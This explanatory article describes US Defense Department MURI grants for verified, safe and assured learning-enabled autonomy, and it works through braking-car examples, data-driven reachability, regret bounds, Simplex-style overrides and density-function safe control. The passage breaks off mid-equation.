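# MURI grants for verified, assured and safe learning-enabled autonomy

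## The grants and the three kinds of guarantee

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), begun in 1985, is a program of the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) that funds basic research by teams of university researchers. Most of its grants go to subjects such as new materials, quantum physics and the ocean. A few have gone to the engineering problem of guaranteeing how a drone, car or robot will behave when at least one of its parts was trained on data. Engineers call such a machine a learning-enabled system. Formal methods are ways of proving that a program or machine meets a written requirement, and control theory is the mathematics of steering a moving thing by feedback. Both were developed for machines whose designers could write down how every part behaves, which they cannot do for a part trained on data.

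### How a team wins a grant

The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research run the program together. Each year they publish a list of topics, each with a page or more on what they want to know and the name of the official responsible, called the topic chief. The offices strongly recommend that teams send a short white paper first. Reviewers say which ideas look promising, and teams submit full proposals some months later. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), drawing on the department's release, reports that reviewers in the fiscal 2026 competition read 451 white papers and 74 full proposals and picked 20 winners, or about one for every 23 white papers.

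The winners shared $150 million, an average of $7.5 million each over five years. This matches the usual ceiling of $1.5 million a year in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, the previous year's call. Awards usually last five years, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* reports four late winners that received three years of funding. The money also depends on satisfactory progress and congressional appropriations.

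Only American universities may receive a MURI grant. Under the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025), companies, defense laboratories and foreign institutions can join the research but must find their funding elsewhere. The work has to be basic research, which the department defines as study without a specific process or product in mind, and the department ordinarily does not restrict its publication. A MURI on self-driving machines therefore produces theorems, algorithms and laboratory demonstrations, most of them published openly, and should not be expected to produce a certified vehicle.

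### The three awards

The department's award lists sort projects by topic number and sponsoring office. The department has no official "safe autonomy" category, so a reader has to identify relevant projects by their aims. Three stand out because the topic or the team's work plan calls for guarantees on systems that learn.

| Sponsor | Fiscal year | Project | Lead investigator | Universities and partners |
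|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 2018 | Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly | Ufuk Topcu | Texas at Austin, Princeton, Northeastern |
| Army | 2020 | Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks | Insup Lee | Pennsylvania, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia |
| Navy | 2021 | Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI (CLEVR-AI) | Mario Sznaier | Northeastern, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Michigan |

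Some of these grants fit the subject better than others. The Navy grant fits most clearly, since its topic in the Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list is "A Dynamics and Control Theory of Safe, Cognitive and Learning Systems", which names both safety and learning. The Air Force topic, in the department's FY2018 list, is about "physically viable" learning for the control of autonomous systems, and verification comes from the title the Texas team gave its project. The Army grant is the loosest fit. Its topic in the FY2020 list, "Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning", doesn't mention vehicles or proofs, and the grant is included because of what the Pennsylvania team planned to do.

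Three grants are on the edge of this topic. Carnegie Mellon's SUCCESS project of 2018 is about machines that assess their own competence. The other two, led from Illinois and George Washington University, appear in the Department of Defense's *FY2023 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list. Both are about open hybrid dynamical systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden switches and exchange signals with their surroundings.

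Later competitions have included related topics but have not clearly added a grant to the table. The Department of Defense's *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* list contains nothing on guarantees for learning systems; its nearest entries are two projects on robots that solve problems in physical surroundings. For fiscal 2025 the Navy office proposed a topic that does fit, "Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions". Any award under it would belong with the three in the table, but the offices may fund no proposal on a published topic, as happened in 2021 with one on genetically modified diatoms. The 22 topics for fiscal 2026 include the monitoring of large generative models and "autonomous skilled performance", but none has safe autonomy as its title.

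### A car and a wall

"Verified", "safe" and "assured" mean different things, although the titles and descriptions of this research use them almost interchangeably. A very simple machine can illustrate the differences.

A car drives toward a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it can stop in four seconds. The distance it covers while braking is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400/10, or 40 m. Ten times a second, a controller measures the car's speed and distance to the wall and sets how hard to brake. The braking changes the speed, which affects the next measurement and therefore the next braking command. The controller and car together form a closed loop. A guarantee has to be about this loop, because the stopping distance depends on both the controller and the car.

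The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. Here it can be a single requirement, that the distance *d* to the wall never falls below zero. A car that stops just touching the wall meets it. The requirement divides the car's states, which are the possible combinations of distance and speed, into permitted and forbidden ones.

Being in a permitted state is not much comfort, though. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has violated nothing yet, and it will hit the wall at 10 m/s however hard it brakes. The useful collection of states is smaller. The safe set contains the states from which some control action can always keep the system out of danger, and for this car these are the states in which *d* is at least *v*²/10, where *v* is the speed. The difference

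*m* = *d* − *v*²/10

is the car's margin. While the car coasts, the margin shrinks at *v* meters per second. Under full braking the distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays where it is. A car that enters full braking with a nonnegative margin therefore keeps it until it stops, and this is the whole proof that the safe set deserves its name.

The reachable set is all the states a system could get to from given starting states within a given time. Suppose the car starts between 50 and 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the controller follows a crude rule of coasting until a reading shows 45 m or less, then braking fully. Since the car covers 2 m between readings, braking begins between 43 and 45 m from the wall, and from then on the margin is fixed at between 3 and 5 m. The reachable set consists of the stretch of coasting at 20 m/s and a narrow band of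 braking states, which ends with the car at rest that distance from the wall.

Nobody can compute this set exactly for real machines, so engineers compute a larger set that is sure to contain it. If the larger set misses the wall, so does the true set, but if it touches the wall, the car may still be safe and the analysis too coarse to show it.

### Verified

A system is verified when someone has proved that a model of it meets its specification. The calculation just given is a small formal verification. Its advantage over testing is that it covers every starting distance from 50 to 100 m, not just the ones a test driver would try.

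Its weakness is that it covers only the model. If the same car follows the same rule on a wet road, where the brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop and hits the wall at between 6.3 and 7.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a car with better braking.

If a neural network trained on recordings of good drivers replaces the rule, the number 45 no longer appears in the code. To verify the new loop, one could try to prove that the network commands full braking at every distance and speed for which the margin lies between 3 and 5 m. The car can lose at most 2 m of margin between readings, so it cannot cross that strip without a reading inside it. A million successful trials would not prove this property, because the strip contains infinitely many points and a network can in principle go wrong between two points at which it was right. If the network worked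 from camera images, even the specification would be hard to write, because someone would have to say precisely which arrays of pixels count as a picture of a wall 45 m away. The Pennsylvania team's work on checking trained networks addresses the verification of loops like this one.

A learned model of the brakes raises a separate difficulty. Twenty test stops might suggest a deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². An engineer who tries to prove the specification for that whole range finds that the old rule fails, because at 4.5 m/s² the car needs 44.4 m to stop and may start braking at 43 m. The proof succeeds if the trigger is moved out to 47 m. Engineers call a guarantee robust if it holds across a whole range of errors or disturbances, and the word appears in two of the three project titles. But the proof assumes the range estimated from the twenty stops and can't establish that it is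 correct.

### Safe

A system is safe when its state stays in the permitted set, either always or with a stated probability. Safety concerns what happens to the car, so a car may be safe even if nobody has proved anything about it. A verified car may still be unsafe, as in the wet road example.

Safety does not strictly require anyone to understand a learned controller. An override that brakes fully once a reading shows a margin of 3 m or less would protect a car that can only coast or brake, whatever the network commanded. This is a simple case of runtime assurance, in which a trusted backup steps in before the system crosses a limit. However, the guarantee must hold during learning as well as afterwards, which is difficult for any method that learns by trial and error. Sznaier, who leads the Navy project, told Northeastern University's news service that a car which learned its surroundings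 by bumping into buildings or people would be "not acceptable". CLEVR-AI's work on safe reinforcement learning and on control designed from data grew out of that objection.

If the strength of the brakes has to be learned, the safe set is also uncertain, because its boundary depends on them. A cautious design draws the boundary for the weakest brakes consistent with the data. If those brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Allowing for this worst case makes the car somewhat less useful.

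The other option is to state a probability. Suppose the deceleration varies from stop to stop and is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². A car that begins braking 45 m out needs at least 4.44 m/s². Its deceleration is lower than that about once in 76 stops, so each stop is safe with probability 98.7%. Over 100 independent stops, the chance of at least one collision is about 73%. A probabilistic guarantee therefore needs to specify whether it covers one stop, one journey or the life of the car.

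Starting at 50 m cuts the failures to roughly one in 30,000. But that figure depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where a few dozen test stops provide no data. It is mostly an assumption about the shape of the curve, and stops on an icy road could prove it wrong.

### Assured

A system is assured when an argument supports the claim that it is safe enough for a stated use, and when people keep the argument and its evidence up to date while the system is in service. The written form of this argument is called an assurance case. For the car, the argument might be that it will not hit the wall because the closed loop meets its specification for any deceleration of 4.5 m/s² or more (shown by proof), the brakes deliver at least that deceleration (shown by brake tests), and the distance sensor is accurate to within a stated number of centimeters (shown by calibration records). A proof can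 be only part of the evidence, because the brakes' performance has to be measured.

Keeping the argument up to date is the demanding part, because brake pads wear and tires age. An assured car would compare its deceleration at each ordinary stop with the 4.5 m/s² that the argument assumes. A run of readings near 4 m/s² would mean that a premise had failed, even without a collision. A person or an automatic procedure would then have to act. Cutting the top speed to 18 m/s would be enough, because at 4 m/s² the car would then stop in 40.5 m. A component that checks for such failures is called a runtime monitor.

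If a learned controller keeps learning, each update produces a different controller that the old proof does not cover. The assurance case therefore has to specify which checks a new version must pass before it drives.

In its 2025 topic, the Office of Naval Research asked for nearly all of this together: courses of action that are "provably or probabilistically safe", ways to notice safety margins that degrade over time, and ways to correct departures from safe conditions. The office wrote that formal methods cannot yet establish sufficient safety margins in a way that is scalable, practical and not too restrictive for military use. It also wanted margins measured in more than one way, including distance to a boundary and time left before a point of no return.

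At 60 m and 20 m/s, with good brakes, the car has a margin of 20 m, or one second of coasting. If the brakes have just weakened to 4 m/s², the true margin is 10 m, or half a second. In that half second the controller has to detect from a few readings that the car no longer matches its model, estimate the new braking well enough to rely on the estimate, and act on it. The Texas team set out to make this kind of learning possible for aircraft and other machines that change during a run.

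## Learning how a system has changed while it is running

The Texas grant funds work on a problem that the Air Force set as Topic 9 of the fiscal 2018 competition. The call, the Office of Naval Research's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, describes autonomous machines that undergo large, abrupt changes and must then discover their own new equations of motion. Ordinary machine learning needs a great deal of training data, but a damaged aircraft has only what its sensors have recorded since the damage. The Air Force wanted the learning to finish before critical failure, with the estimate of the time remaining revised as the search went on. It also asked for bounded uncertainty within a finite time, because a proof that the model will eventually become accurate would be little use in the time available. Physical laws and other prior knowledge could speed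 up the search.

Ufuk Topcu, the lead investigator, is an aerospace engineer who works on formal methods and control. UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu Leads $7.5 Million Project to Create Truly Autonomous Systems* (2018) names two Texas mathematicians, Arie Israel and Rachel Ward, as core members. Israel had studied how much one can deduce from sparse data, though the algorithms were slow, and Ward specializes in fast algorithms for learning and optimization. The Princeton mathematician Charles Fefferman worked with Clarence Rowley, a Princeton engineer, on the theory of optimal control under ignorance. The announcement names none of the Northeastern researchers.

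The Air Force Office of Scientific Research's page on the award, *Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly*, lists three thrusts. The learning thrust combines measurements with side information (what engineers know about a system before data arrive) to bound the model's error. The verification thrust uses the learned model to judge whether the aircraft can keep flying safely if flown in a given way, and how likely it is to fail. The joint learning and control thrust addresses the risk that the input that reveals most about the damage may also bring the aircraft closer to a crash. The team did not promise that every aircraft would survive, because some damage is fatal, and the system should recognize when it is.

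### From two measurements to a bound

The most useful side information is often a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Let *f*(*x*) be something unknown, such as the drag on an aircraft at speed *x*, and suppose that *f* changes by at most *L* for each unit change in *x*. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. One measurement at a point *x*ᵢ then restricts *f* everywhere:

*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *L*|*x* − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *L*|*x* − *x*ᵢ|.

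If *L* = 0.5 and measurements give *f*(1) = 2 and *f*(3) = 2.4, the measurement at 1 puts *f*(2) between 1.5 and 2.5, and the measurement at 3 puts it between 1.9 and 2.9. Together they put *f*(2) between 1.9 and 2.5, without a measurement at 2 or an assumed formula for *f*.

More side information narrows the interval. For example, if physics implies that *f* never decreases as *x* increases, then *f*(2) must lie between 2 and 2.4. Measurement error widens the original interval to between 1.8 and 2.6 if each reading may be off by 0.1.

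Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020), in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems*, built a method on this idea and credited Air Force grant FA9550-19-1-0005, the number of the MURI award, along with NASA. They consider systems of the form

*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*,

where *x* is the state, *ẋ* its rate of change and *u* the control input. The function *f* describes what the machine does with its controls at zero, and *G* describes how strongly the controls act. Both are unknown, and the sensors register only their combined effect.

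Interval arithmetic can partly separate *f* and *G*. Suppose that *f* lies between 0 and 1, *G* lies between 0 and 2, and an input of 2 produces a rate of exactly 3. Then 2*G* must lie between 2 and 3, so *G* lies between 1 and 1.5. The algorithm makes this deduction at every data point, uses *L* to extend the result to other states, and repeats both steps until the intervals stop shrinking. If the input was always zero, the data contain no information about *G*, however many readings there are. The paper therefore suggests occasionally applying inputs that are poor for the immediate task but informative.

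### From the bound to a choice of control

An interval for the rate of change leads to an interval for the next state. Suppose that *x* starts at 2 and, with no control, changes at the rate *f* from the numerical example. To find where *x* can be 0.1 seconds later, we first guess that it stays between 2 and 2.3. Given the two measurements, *f* lies between 1.9 and 2.65 over that range. At those rates *x* rises by 0.19 to 0.265, which confirms the guess and places the new state between 2.19 and 2.265. Repeating the calculation from each new interval gives an enclosure of the reachable set, although the enclosure tends to widen with each step.

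Djeumou and colleagues developed an algorithm for this task, DaTaReach, which handles many state variables and adds a second-order correction. They prove that its enclosure contains every state the true system could reach if the limits and noise bounds are right.

A companion algorithm, DaTaControl, chooses the input. Each possible input has its own enclosure of next states, and a cost function scores the outcomes, for example by the squared distance from a desired pitch angle. Since the next state is uncertain, so is its cost. DaTaControl scores each input either by the most favorable state in the enclosure or by one representative state, which keeps the optimization fast. The gap between the resulting cost estimate and the lowest cost achievable with known dynamics provably shrinks as the enclosure narrows.

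This is weaker than a safety guarantee, because the theorem Djeumou and colleagues prove guarantees the enclosure but doesn't require the controller to keep the whole enclosure away from the ground. A more cautious controller would judge each input by its worst possible outcome. They describe such a controller in a remark, but they do not analyze or test it.

The car approaching a wall illustrates the cautious choice. Suppose its brakes may have weakened, and the engineer knows only that they slow it at 4 to 6 m/s². From 20 m/s it needs 33 to 50 m to stop, so it must start braking 50 m from the wall to be sure of stopping in time. Now suppose the car brakes fully for half a second and its speed falls by 2.5 m/s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. If deceleration is constant under full braking, it is between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 38 to 42 m, so on its next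 approach the car can brake 8 m later with the same certainty.

The test adds no risk for the car, because full braking is also the safest thing it can do. But an aircraft that has to move a damaged rudder to find out what the rudder still does may lose height or stability.

### A damaged airliner and a diving F-16

The 2020 paper tests DaTaControl in simulations of a unicycle, a quadrotor and a damaged airliner. The airliner is a simplified model of a Boeing 747 about to land, with terms added to imitate damage to the horizontal stabilizer. The controller started with ten readings taken a hundredth of a second apart. Its side information consisted of loose values of *L*, which quantities affect which others, and the fact that the pitch angle changes at the pitch rate. It outperformed SINDYc, which fits a short formula from a library of functions, and DeePC, which plans directly from recorded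 inputs and outputs. Both of those methods failed once the readings contained noise. The paper reports that, across all the tests, DaTaControl ran three to five orders of magnitude faster than the methods it was compared with.

*Learning How to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) extended the approach to planning several steps ahead and tested it on a simulated F-16 in a steep dive at low altitude. The model has 13 state variables and four control inputs. The algorithm had the standard equations for a rigid body in flight but not the aerodynamic forces and moments, so it started without a model of how the controls would affect the aircraft. It pulled the aircraft out of the dive, while the simulator's built-in controller and SINDYc both crashed. Each calculation finished within the simulator's control step, which matters for a method meant to run during an emergency.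 A conference poster on the F-16 study, *On-The-Fly, Data-driven Reachability Analysis and Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Zutshi and Topcu, 2021), credits both the MURI and DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

The abstract of *On-the-fly, data-driven reachability analysis and control of unknown systems*, on Djeumou's web page, attributes the recovery to elementary physics and measurements from the dive alone. Djeumou and Topcu's longer account qualifies this, because they estimated the values of *L* for the F-16 from 1,000 data points. They used the same number for their simulated robots and collected those points before the trial began. A real aircraft would need a source for these limits that remained valid after the damage.

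The robot tests also show that the method depends heavily on side information. With 1,000 readings from a single trial, the algorithm performed about as well as reinforcement learning systems that had trained on ten million interactions. But for a swimming robot and a running one, it needed the mass matrix, which describes how the robot's mass resists motion in each joint. Without it, the enclosures grew so large that the algorithm failed to learn.

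### Regret: the cost of not knowing

An enclosure leaves open how much a controller should sacrifice in order to learn. Fefferman, Rowley and their co-authors studied this question in one of the simplest systems where it arises. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, consider a particle on a line that moves according to

d*q* = (*aq* + *u*) d*t* + d*W*.

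Here *q* is the position, *u* is the controller's push and d*W* is a random disturbance. The number *a* is unknown. If it is positive, the particle tends to move away from zero, and it moves faster when *a* is larger. A penalty of *q*² + *u*² per unit of time accumulates until a fixed deadline, so the controller should hold the particle near zero without pushing too hard. The motivating example is a pilot trying to land after suddenly losing a wing, who cannot wait for a controller that performs well only on average over a long time. This paper also credits the MURI grant.

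Regret compares a strategy's expected cost with that of an opponent who knows *a* and plays perfectly. If the strategy costs 12 and the opponent's costs 10, the additive regret is 2 and the multiplicative regret is 1.2. A difference of 2 means little when costs run to millions, and a ratio means little when both costs are negligible. The paper therefore also defines a hybrid regret, 12/(10 + *γ*), where *γ* is a cost small enough to ignore. Since *a* is unknown, a strategy is judged by its worst regret over all values *a* could take.

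They start with a controller that has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of *a*. The particle's whole history then matters only through two running totals:

*ζ*₁ = ∫ *q* (d*q* − *u* d*t*) and *ζ*₂ = ∫ *q*² d*t*.

The ratio *ζ*₁/*ζ*₂ is the least-squares estimate of *a*, and *ζ*₂ measures how much evidence supports it. Because *ζ*₂ grows only while the particle is away from zero, a controller that held the particle exactly at zero would learn nothing about *a*. The best push depends only on the position, the time, *ζ*₁ and *ζ*₂, and is found by solving a partial differential equation.

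Carruth and colleagues also consider the case with no prior, where *a* is known only to lie in a bounded range. They prove that the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret is the one that would be optimal for somebody who believed that *a* could take only finitely many values, with specific probabilities. The strategy's regret reaches its maximum at exactly those values. No other strategy does better on average under those probabilities, so any other strategy must do at least as badly at one or more of the values. The other strategy's worst-case regret is therefore at least as large.

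*Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where *a* may be any real number. For any *ε* above zero, it constructs strategies whose hybrid regret is within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the smallest possible.

These theorems assume, without proof, that the differential equation has a sufficiently well-behaved solution. Numerical solutions by Carruth and colleagues appear to confirm this. The problem is also much simpler than controlling a damaged aircraft, since it has one dimension, one unknown and a push whose effect is known. For the case where the push could work either forward or backward, Carruth and colleagues offer only conjectures about the optimal strategy. They expect that it would sometimes require an infinitely hard push to reveal the direction at once. Because regret concerns expected cost, a strategy with low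 regret may still let the particle stray far from zero on some runs.

### Three minutes of flight data

Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, used side information differently and flew a real machine, with support from the MURI and the National Science Foundation. Their model of a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, is a stochastic differential equation:

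d*x* = *f*(*x*, *u*) d*t* + *Σ*(*x*, *u*) d*W*.

The term *f* gives the expected motion, and *Σ* gives the scatter around it. The authors built the laws of rigid-body motion into *f* and used training to learn the mass and inertia, the thrust for each motor command, and the remaining aerodynamic forces. A separate network sets *Σ*. Its training penalizes any slope in the scatter at recorded states and rewards a steep rise around them, up to a fixed maximum. The predictions therefore spread out more in conditions the drone has never encountered.

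The training data came from three manual flights totaling 203 seconds, with 100 readings a second. The drone then used the model to plan its own motor commands while flying a figure eight. It stayed on course with a root-mean-square error of 15 cm, at speeds up to 3.6 m/s and tilts up to 32°. The paper describes these as nearly twice the maximum in the training data, but it gives that maximum as 2.7 m/s and 23°, so the flight exceeded it by about a third in speed and two fifths in tilt. The speed and tilt were roughly double the range that held 95% of the data, which is still an impressive extrapolation from so little flying.

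In simulation, researchers trained a controller to swing up a pole on a cart, using a model learned from 20,000 interactions. It did about as well as a controller that had learned by trial and error from 600,000 interactions. With less varied data, it did not do as well until the researchers built more physics into the model.

The scatter in this model is an estimate shaped by training. Unlike the enclosures of DaTaReach, it has no theorem showing that the true motion stays inside it. The hexacopter experiment is therefore good evidence that knowledge of physics reduces the need for data, but it does not verify the drone.

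### When the assumptions fail

DaTaReach's intervals are guaranteed to contain the true values only if *L* is large enough. If the true limit in the earlier example is 1 instead of 0.5, the same two measurements allow *f*(2) to be anywhere between 1.4 and 3, so a true value of 2.8 would fall outside the computed interval. Data can sometimes reveal that *L* is too small. For example, if *f*(3) had been 3.4, no value of *f*(2) would have satisfied both restrictions. But data that fit *L* do not confirm it, since *f* may be steeper between the measurements.

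An estimate of *L* taken from the steepest slope in exact data may be too low but is never too high. Djeumou and Topcu acknowledge that estimating the limits weakens the guarantee, and they describe their own values for the robots as underestimates. An engineer can choose a larger *L* for safety, but in the example, doubling *L* widens the interval from 0.6 to 1.6. Choosing *L* is hardest just after damage, when limits measured on the intact aircraft may no longer apply.

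Unbounded noise causes a different failure. The proofs require every error to stay within a stated bound, but engineers often model sensor noise with a bell curve, which has no bound. If they set the bound at three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 exceeds it, and the chance of at least one violation among 1,000 independent readings is 93%. One violation is enough to cause the failure, because the algorithm intersects its intervals and never restores a value that it has wrongly excluded.

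The method also needs the rate of change of each state, which is harder to measure than the state itself. The noisy airliner test allowed errors of 0.01 in both. Calculating the rates from successive readings a hundredth of a second apart could have turned errors of 0.01 in the readings into errors of 2 in the rates. The 2020 paper's tests of robustness to noise therefore assume more accurate rates than this calculation would give.

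Adding variables makes the calculation harder in two ways. First, the time step must be shorter. Djeumou and colleagues prove that a suitable enclosure exists if the step is short enough, and if each of *n* variables has the same overall limit *L*, the step must be shorter than 1/(*nL*). For their three-variable unicycle the limit was 0.123 seconds, and they used 0.1. Second, the data become sparse. Covering a 13-dimensional box as finely as ten evenly spaced points cover a line takes 10¹³ points, so most states of an F-16 are far from any measurement.

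According to the paper, side information removes many of these dimensions. If the forces on an aircraft do not depend on how far north it is, the algorithm can ignore that variable when it extends a measurement to other states. A controller also needs tight bounds only near its current path. This explains how the F-16 simulation could succeed, but it gives no assurance for a machine that engineers know less about.

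The MURI's five-year term is over, and parts of its work have passed into other programs. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program includes the reachability and control algorithms among its tools, on a page titled *DaTaReachControl*. More recent research has sought to compute guaranteed reachable sets without a starting model or data collected beforehand. Combining physics with learning has become common enough for a tutorial. *Safe Physics-informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, published in 2025, covers reachability analysis and several other ways of enforcing safety, but still calls safety and stability "a critical challenge". The Navy's 2025 topic came seven years after the Texas award and covered many of the same subjects.

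## Safe reinforcement learning and control designed from data

The Texas algorithms learn a model of the machine. In reinforcement learning, the controller itself changes as it tries actions and favors those that score well, and the machine has to stay safe during this process. One option is runtime assurance, in which a trusted controller outside the learner takes over at the edge of the safe set. Another is to build the protection into the method that produces the controller, so that the controller comes with a proof of safety. The Navy grant was based on the premise that safety should not depend on overrides alone.

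### An override at the edge of the safe set

The usual form of override is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a switch that selects between them. The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network that keeps changing during operation.

The difficulty is knowing when to switch. Suppose a learner drives the car toward the wall at 20 m/s, and the brakes can slow it by at least 4 m/s², so the car needs up to 50 m to stop. If the switch checks the car only every 0.1 seconds and the learner may accelerate at 3 m/s², switching at 50 m is too late. Just after a check, the learner could cover 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s before the next one, and from that speed the car needs 51.5 m. The override must therefore start about 53.5 m from the wall.

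In general, the learner keeps control only if the worst it could do before the next check would still leave the car inside the safe set. If tests show that the brakes always deliver at least 4.8 m/s², the same calculation gives 44.9 m, and the learner can drive 8.6 m farther before it has to give up control.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) developed a version of the override for machines whose equations engineers know only roughly. They acknowledge four earlier MURIs, including the Navy's "Embedded Humans", so the program was funding overrides well before the three awards in this subject.

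They put everything that the known equations leave out into a disturbance and assume a range for it at each state. They then treat safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and the disturbance tries to cause it. The value of the game, *V*(*x*), is the closest the machine comes to failure from state *x* if both sides play perfectly. For the car with the weakest brakes, *V* is *d* − *v*²/8, which is the margin again. The switching rule is

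- if *V*(*x*) > 0, apply the learner's action;
- otherwise, apply the action that raises *V* most under the worst disturbance.

The assumed range of disturbances has to be wide enough to contain the actual disturbance but narrow enough to leave the learner room to explore. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a bell curve for the disturbance at every state, including states the machine has not visited. They use the central 95% of each curve as the range and recompute *V*, which can take seconds or minutes. Between updates, a faster test recalculates the probability that the range is right at the current state. If that probability drops too low, the override takes over, even in the middle of the safe set.

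The guarantee holds if the range is right at every state with one particular value of *V* between the machine's current value and zero, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Suppose the car's brakes perform as assumed at every speed and distance where the margin is exactly 3 m. The car must pass through one of those states before it can lose its last 3 m of margin, and there the override can keep the margin from shrinking further. Checking all the states with a given value of *V* in flight is too slow, so the experiments checked only the current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

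### A quadrotor that starts by falling

In the first experiment, a quadrotor began in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller set to zero, and fell. At the edge of the safe set, the override commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The override kept stepping in for some time, which slowed the learning because flying under the override's commands taught the learner little about the effects of its own. After about 40 seconds, the learner managed to climb. By 60 seconds, the quadrotor was roughly following a path that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor, without ever having crashed.

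The second experiment tested the updates. A safe set computed from only 10 seconds of data was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the limit of the assumed range, and the override kept it away from the ground until 20 seconds of data produced a better estimate. In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor avoided the air near the fan when the test of the model was running, but hit the ground repeatedly when the same override ran without that test.

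The fan experiment shows why an override should not rely on its model without checking it, but the model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the game calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly as variables are added. The 95% also applies to each state separately, so it is not the probability that a whole flight is safe.

Even so, this limit is much stricter than what most "safe" reinforcement learning imposes. A common approach is to maximize reward while keeping the expected value of some measure of harm within a limit. If the measure is the speed at which the car hits the wall and the limit is an average of 0.02 m/s, a car that hits the wall at 20 m/s once in every 1,000 runs is within the limit. Another approach subtracts a penalty for risk from the reward. Fisac and colleagues note that an early method of this kind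 allowed more general learning strategies than switching among safe controllers did, but gave no guarantees.

### The Navy's alternative

In Topic 8 of its fiscal 2021 call, the Office of Naval Research asked researchers to rethink AI methods as an integral part of control loops, rather than leave them as foreign bodies with "strict bounding, run-time monitoring, and correction as the only path to safety". The topic did not reject overrides.

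Control engineers already run convex optimization solvers inside feedback loops because they can prove that a solver will find a feasible answer and how good that answer will be. With this as the precedent, the Navy wanted to know which properties an AI method would need for a similar proof about the whole system. It also wanted simpler forms of AI that perform as well as the originals, and feedback mechanisms modeled on human and animal intelligence.

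The winning project, CLEVR-AI, received $7.5 million over five years. Sznaier's team at Northeastern includes Octavia Camps, Milad Siami and Eduardo Sontag. The eight-person team also includes biologists who study electric fish (Ramjug, 2021, *AI can't land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency*). Sznaier hoped to learn from them how a machine can change its behavior to sense its surroundings better. This problem is close to the Texas team's problem of choosing informative inputs.

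Necmiye Ozay's group at Michigan received $900,000 of the total, according to the University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer*. Its tasks include reverse-engineering neural networks and working out when control methods should replace learned ones. Ozay's example is parallel parking with limited sensors. The car has to remember how far through the maneuver it is, but a feedforward network responds only to its current input. Control theory can therefore rule out that type of network before anyone trains it. The announcements do not name the members at Berkeley and Johns Hopkins.

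### One controller for every system that fits the data

The usual way to control an unknown machine is to estimate its equations and then design a controller for the estimate, which is never exactly right. Control designed from data can skip the estimate and look for a single controller that works for every system consistent with the measurements.

Suppose the next state of a machine is *x*′ = *ax* + *u*, where *u* is the control input and *a* is unknown. When *x* = 1 and *u* = 0, a measurement of the next state gives 1.2, with an error of at most 0.1. So *a* is between 1.1 and 1.3, and without control the state would grow at every step. With the rule *u* = −1.2*x*, the next state is (*a* − 1.2)*x*, which is at most a tenth the size of *x* for every possible *a*. The rule therefore stabilizes the machine even though *a* is not known exactly. But if the error could be as large as 1, *a* could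 be anything from 0.2 to 2.2, and no fixed multiple of *x* would stabilize all of those systems.

Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data-Driven Safe Control using Density Functions*, extended this idea from stability to avoiding unsafe states. Sznaier is a co-author, and the paper credits both the CLEVR-AI grant and the Air Force grant behind the Texas project. It considers systems of the form

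*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* + *w*,

where *f* and *g* are polynomials with unknown coefficients and *w* is a bounded disturbance that continues while the controller is running. Each noisy measurement rules out some combinations of coefficients. What remains is a many-sided region containing every system consistent with the data.

The proof of safety is a function *ρ*, called a density function. It is nonnegative at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one, and wherever it equals zero it increases along the motion. To get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the system would have to take *ρ* down through zero, so it never gets there. Finding *ρ* and the controller *u* together is hard, because the conditions multiply the unknown coefficients of one by those of the other. Zheng and colleagues search for *ρ* and the product *ψ* = *ρu* instead. Their main condition is

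∇·[*ρ*(*f* + *w*) + *ψg*] − *ρh* > 0,

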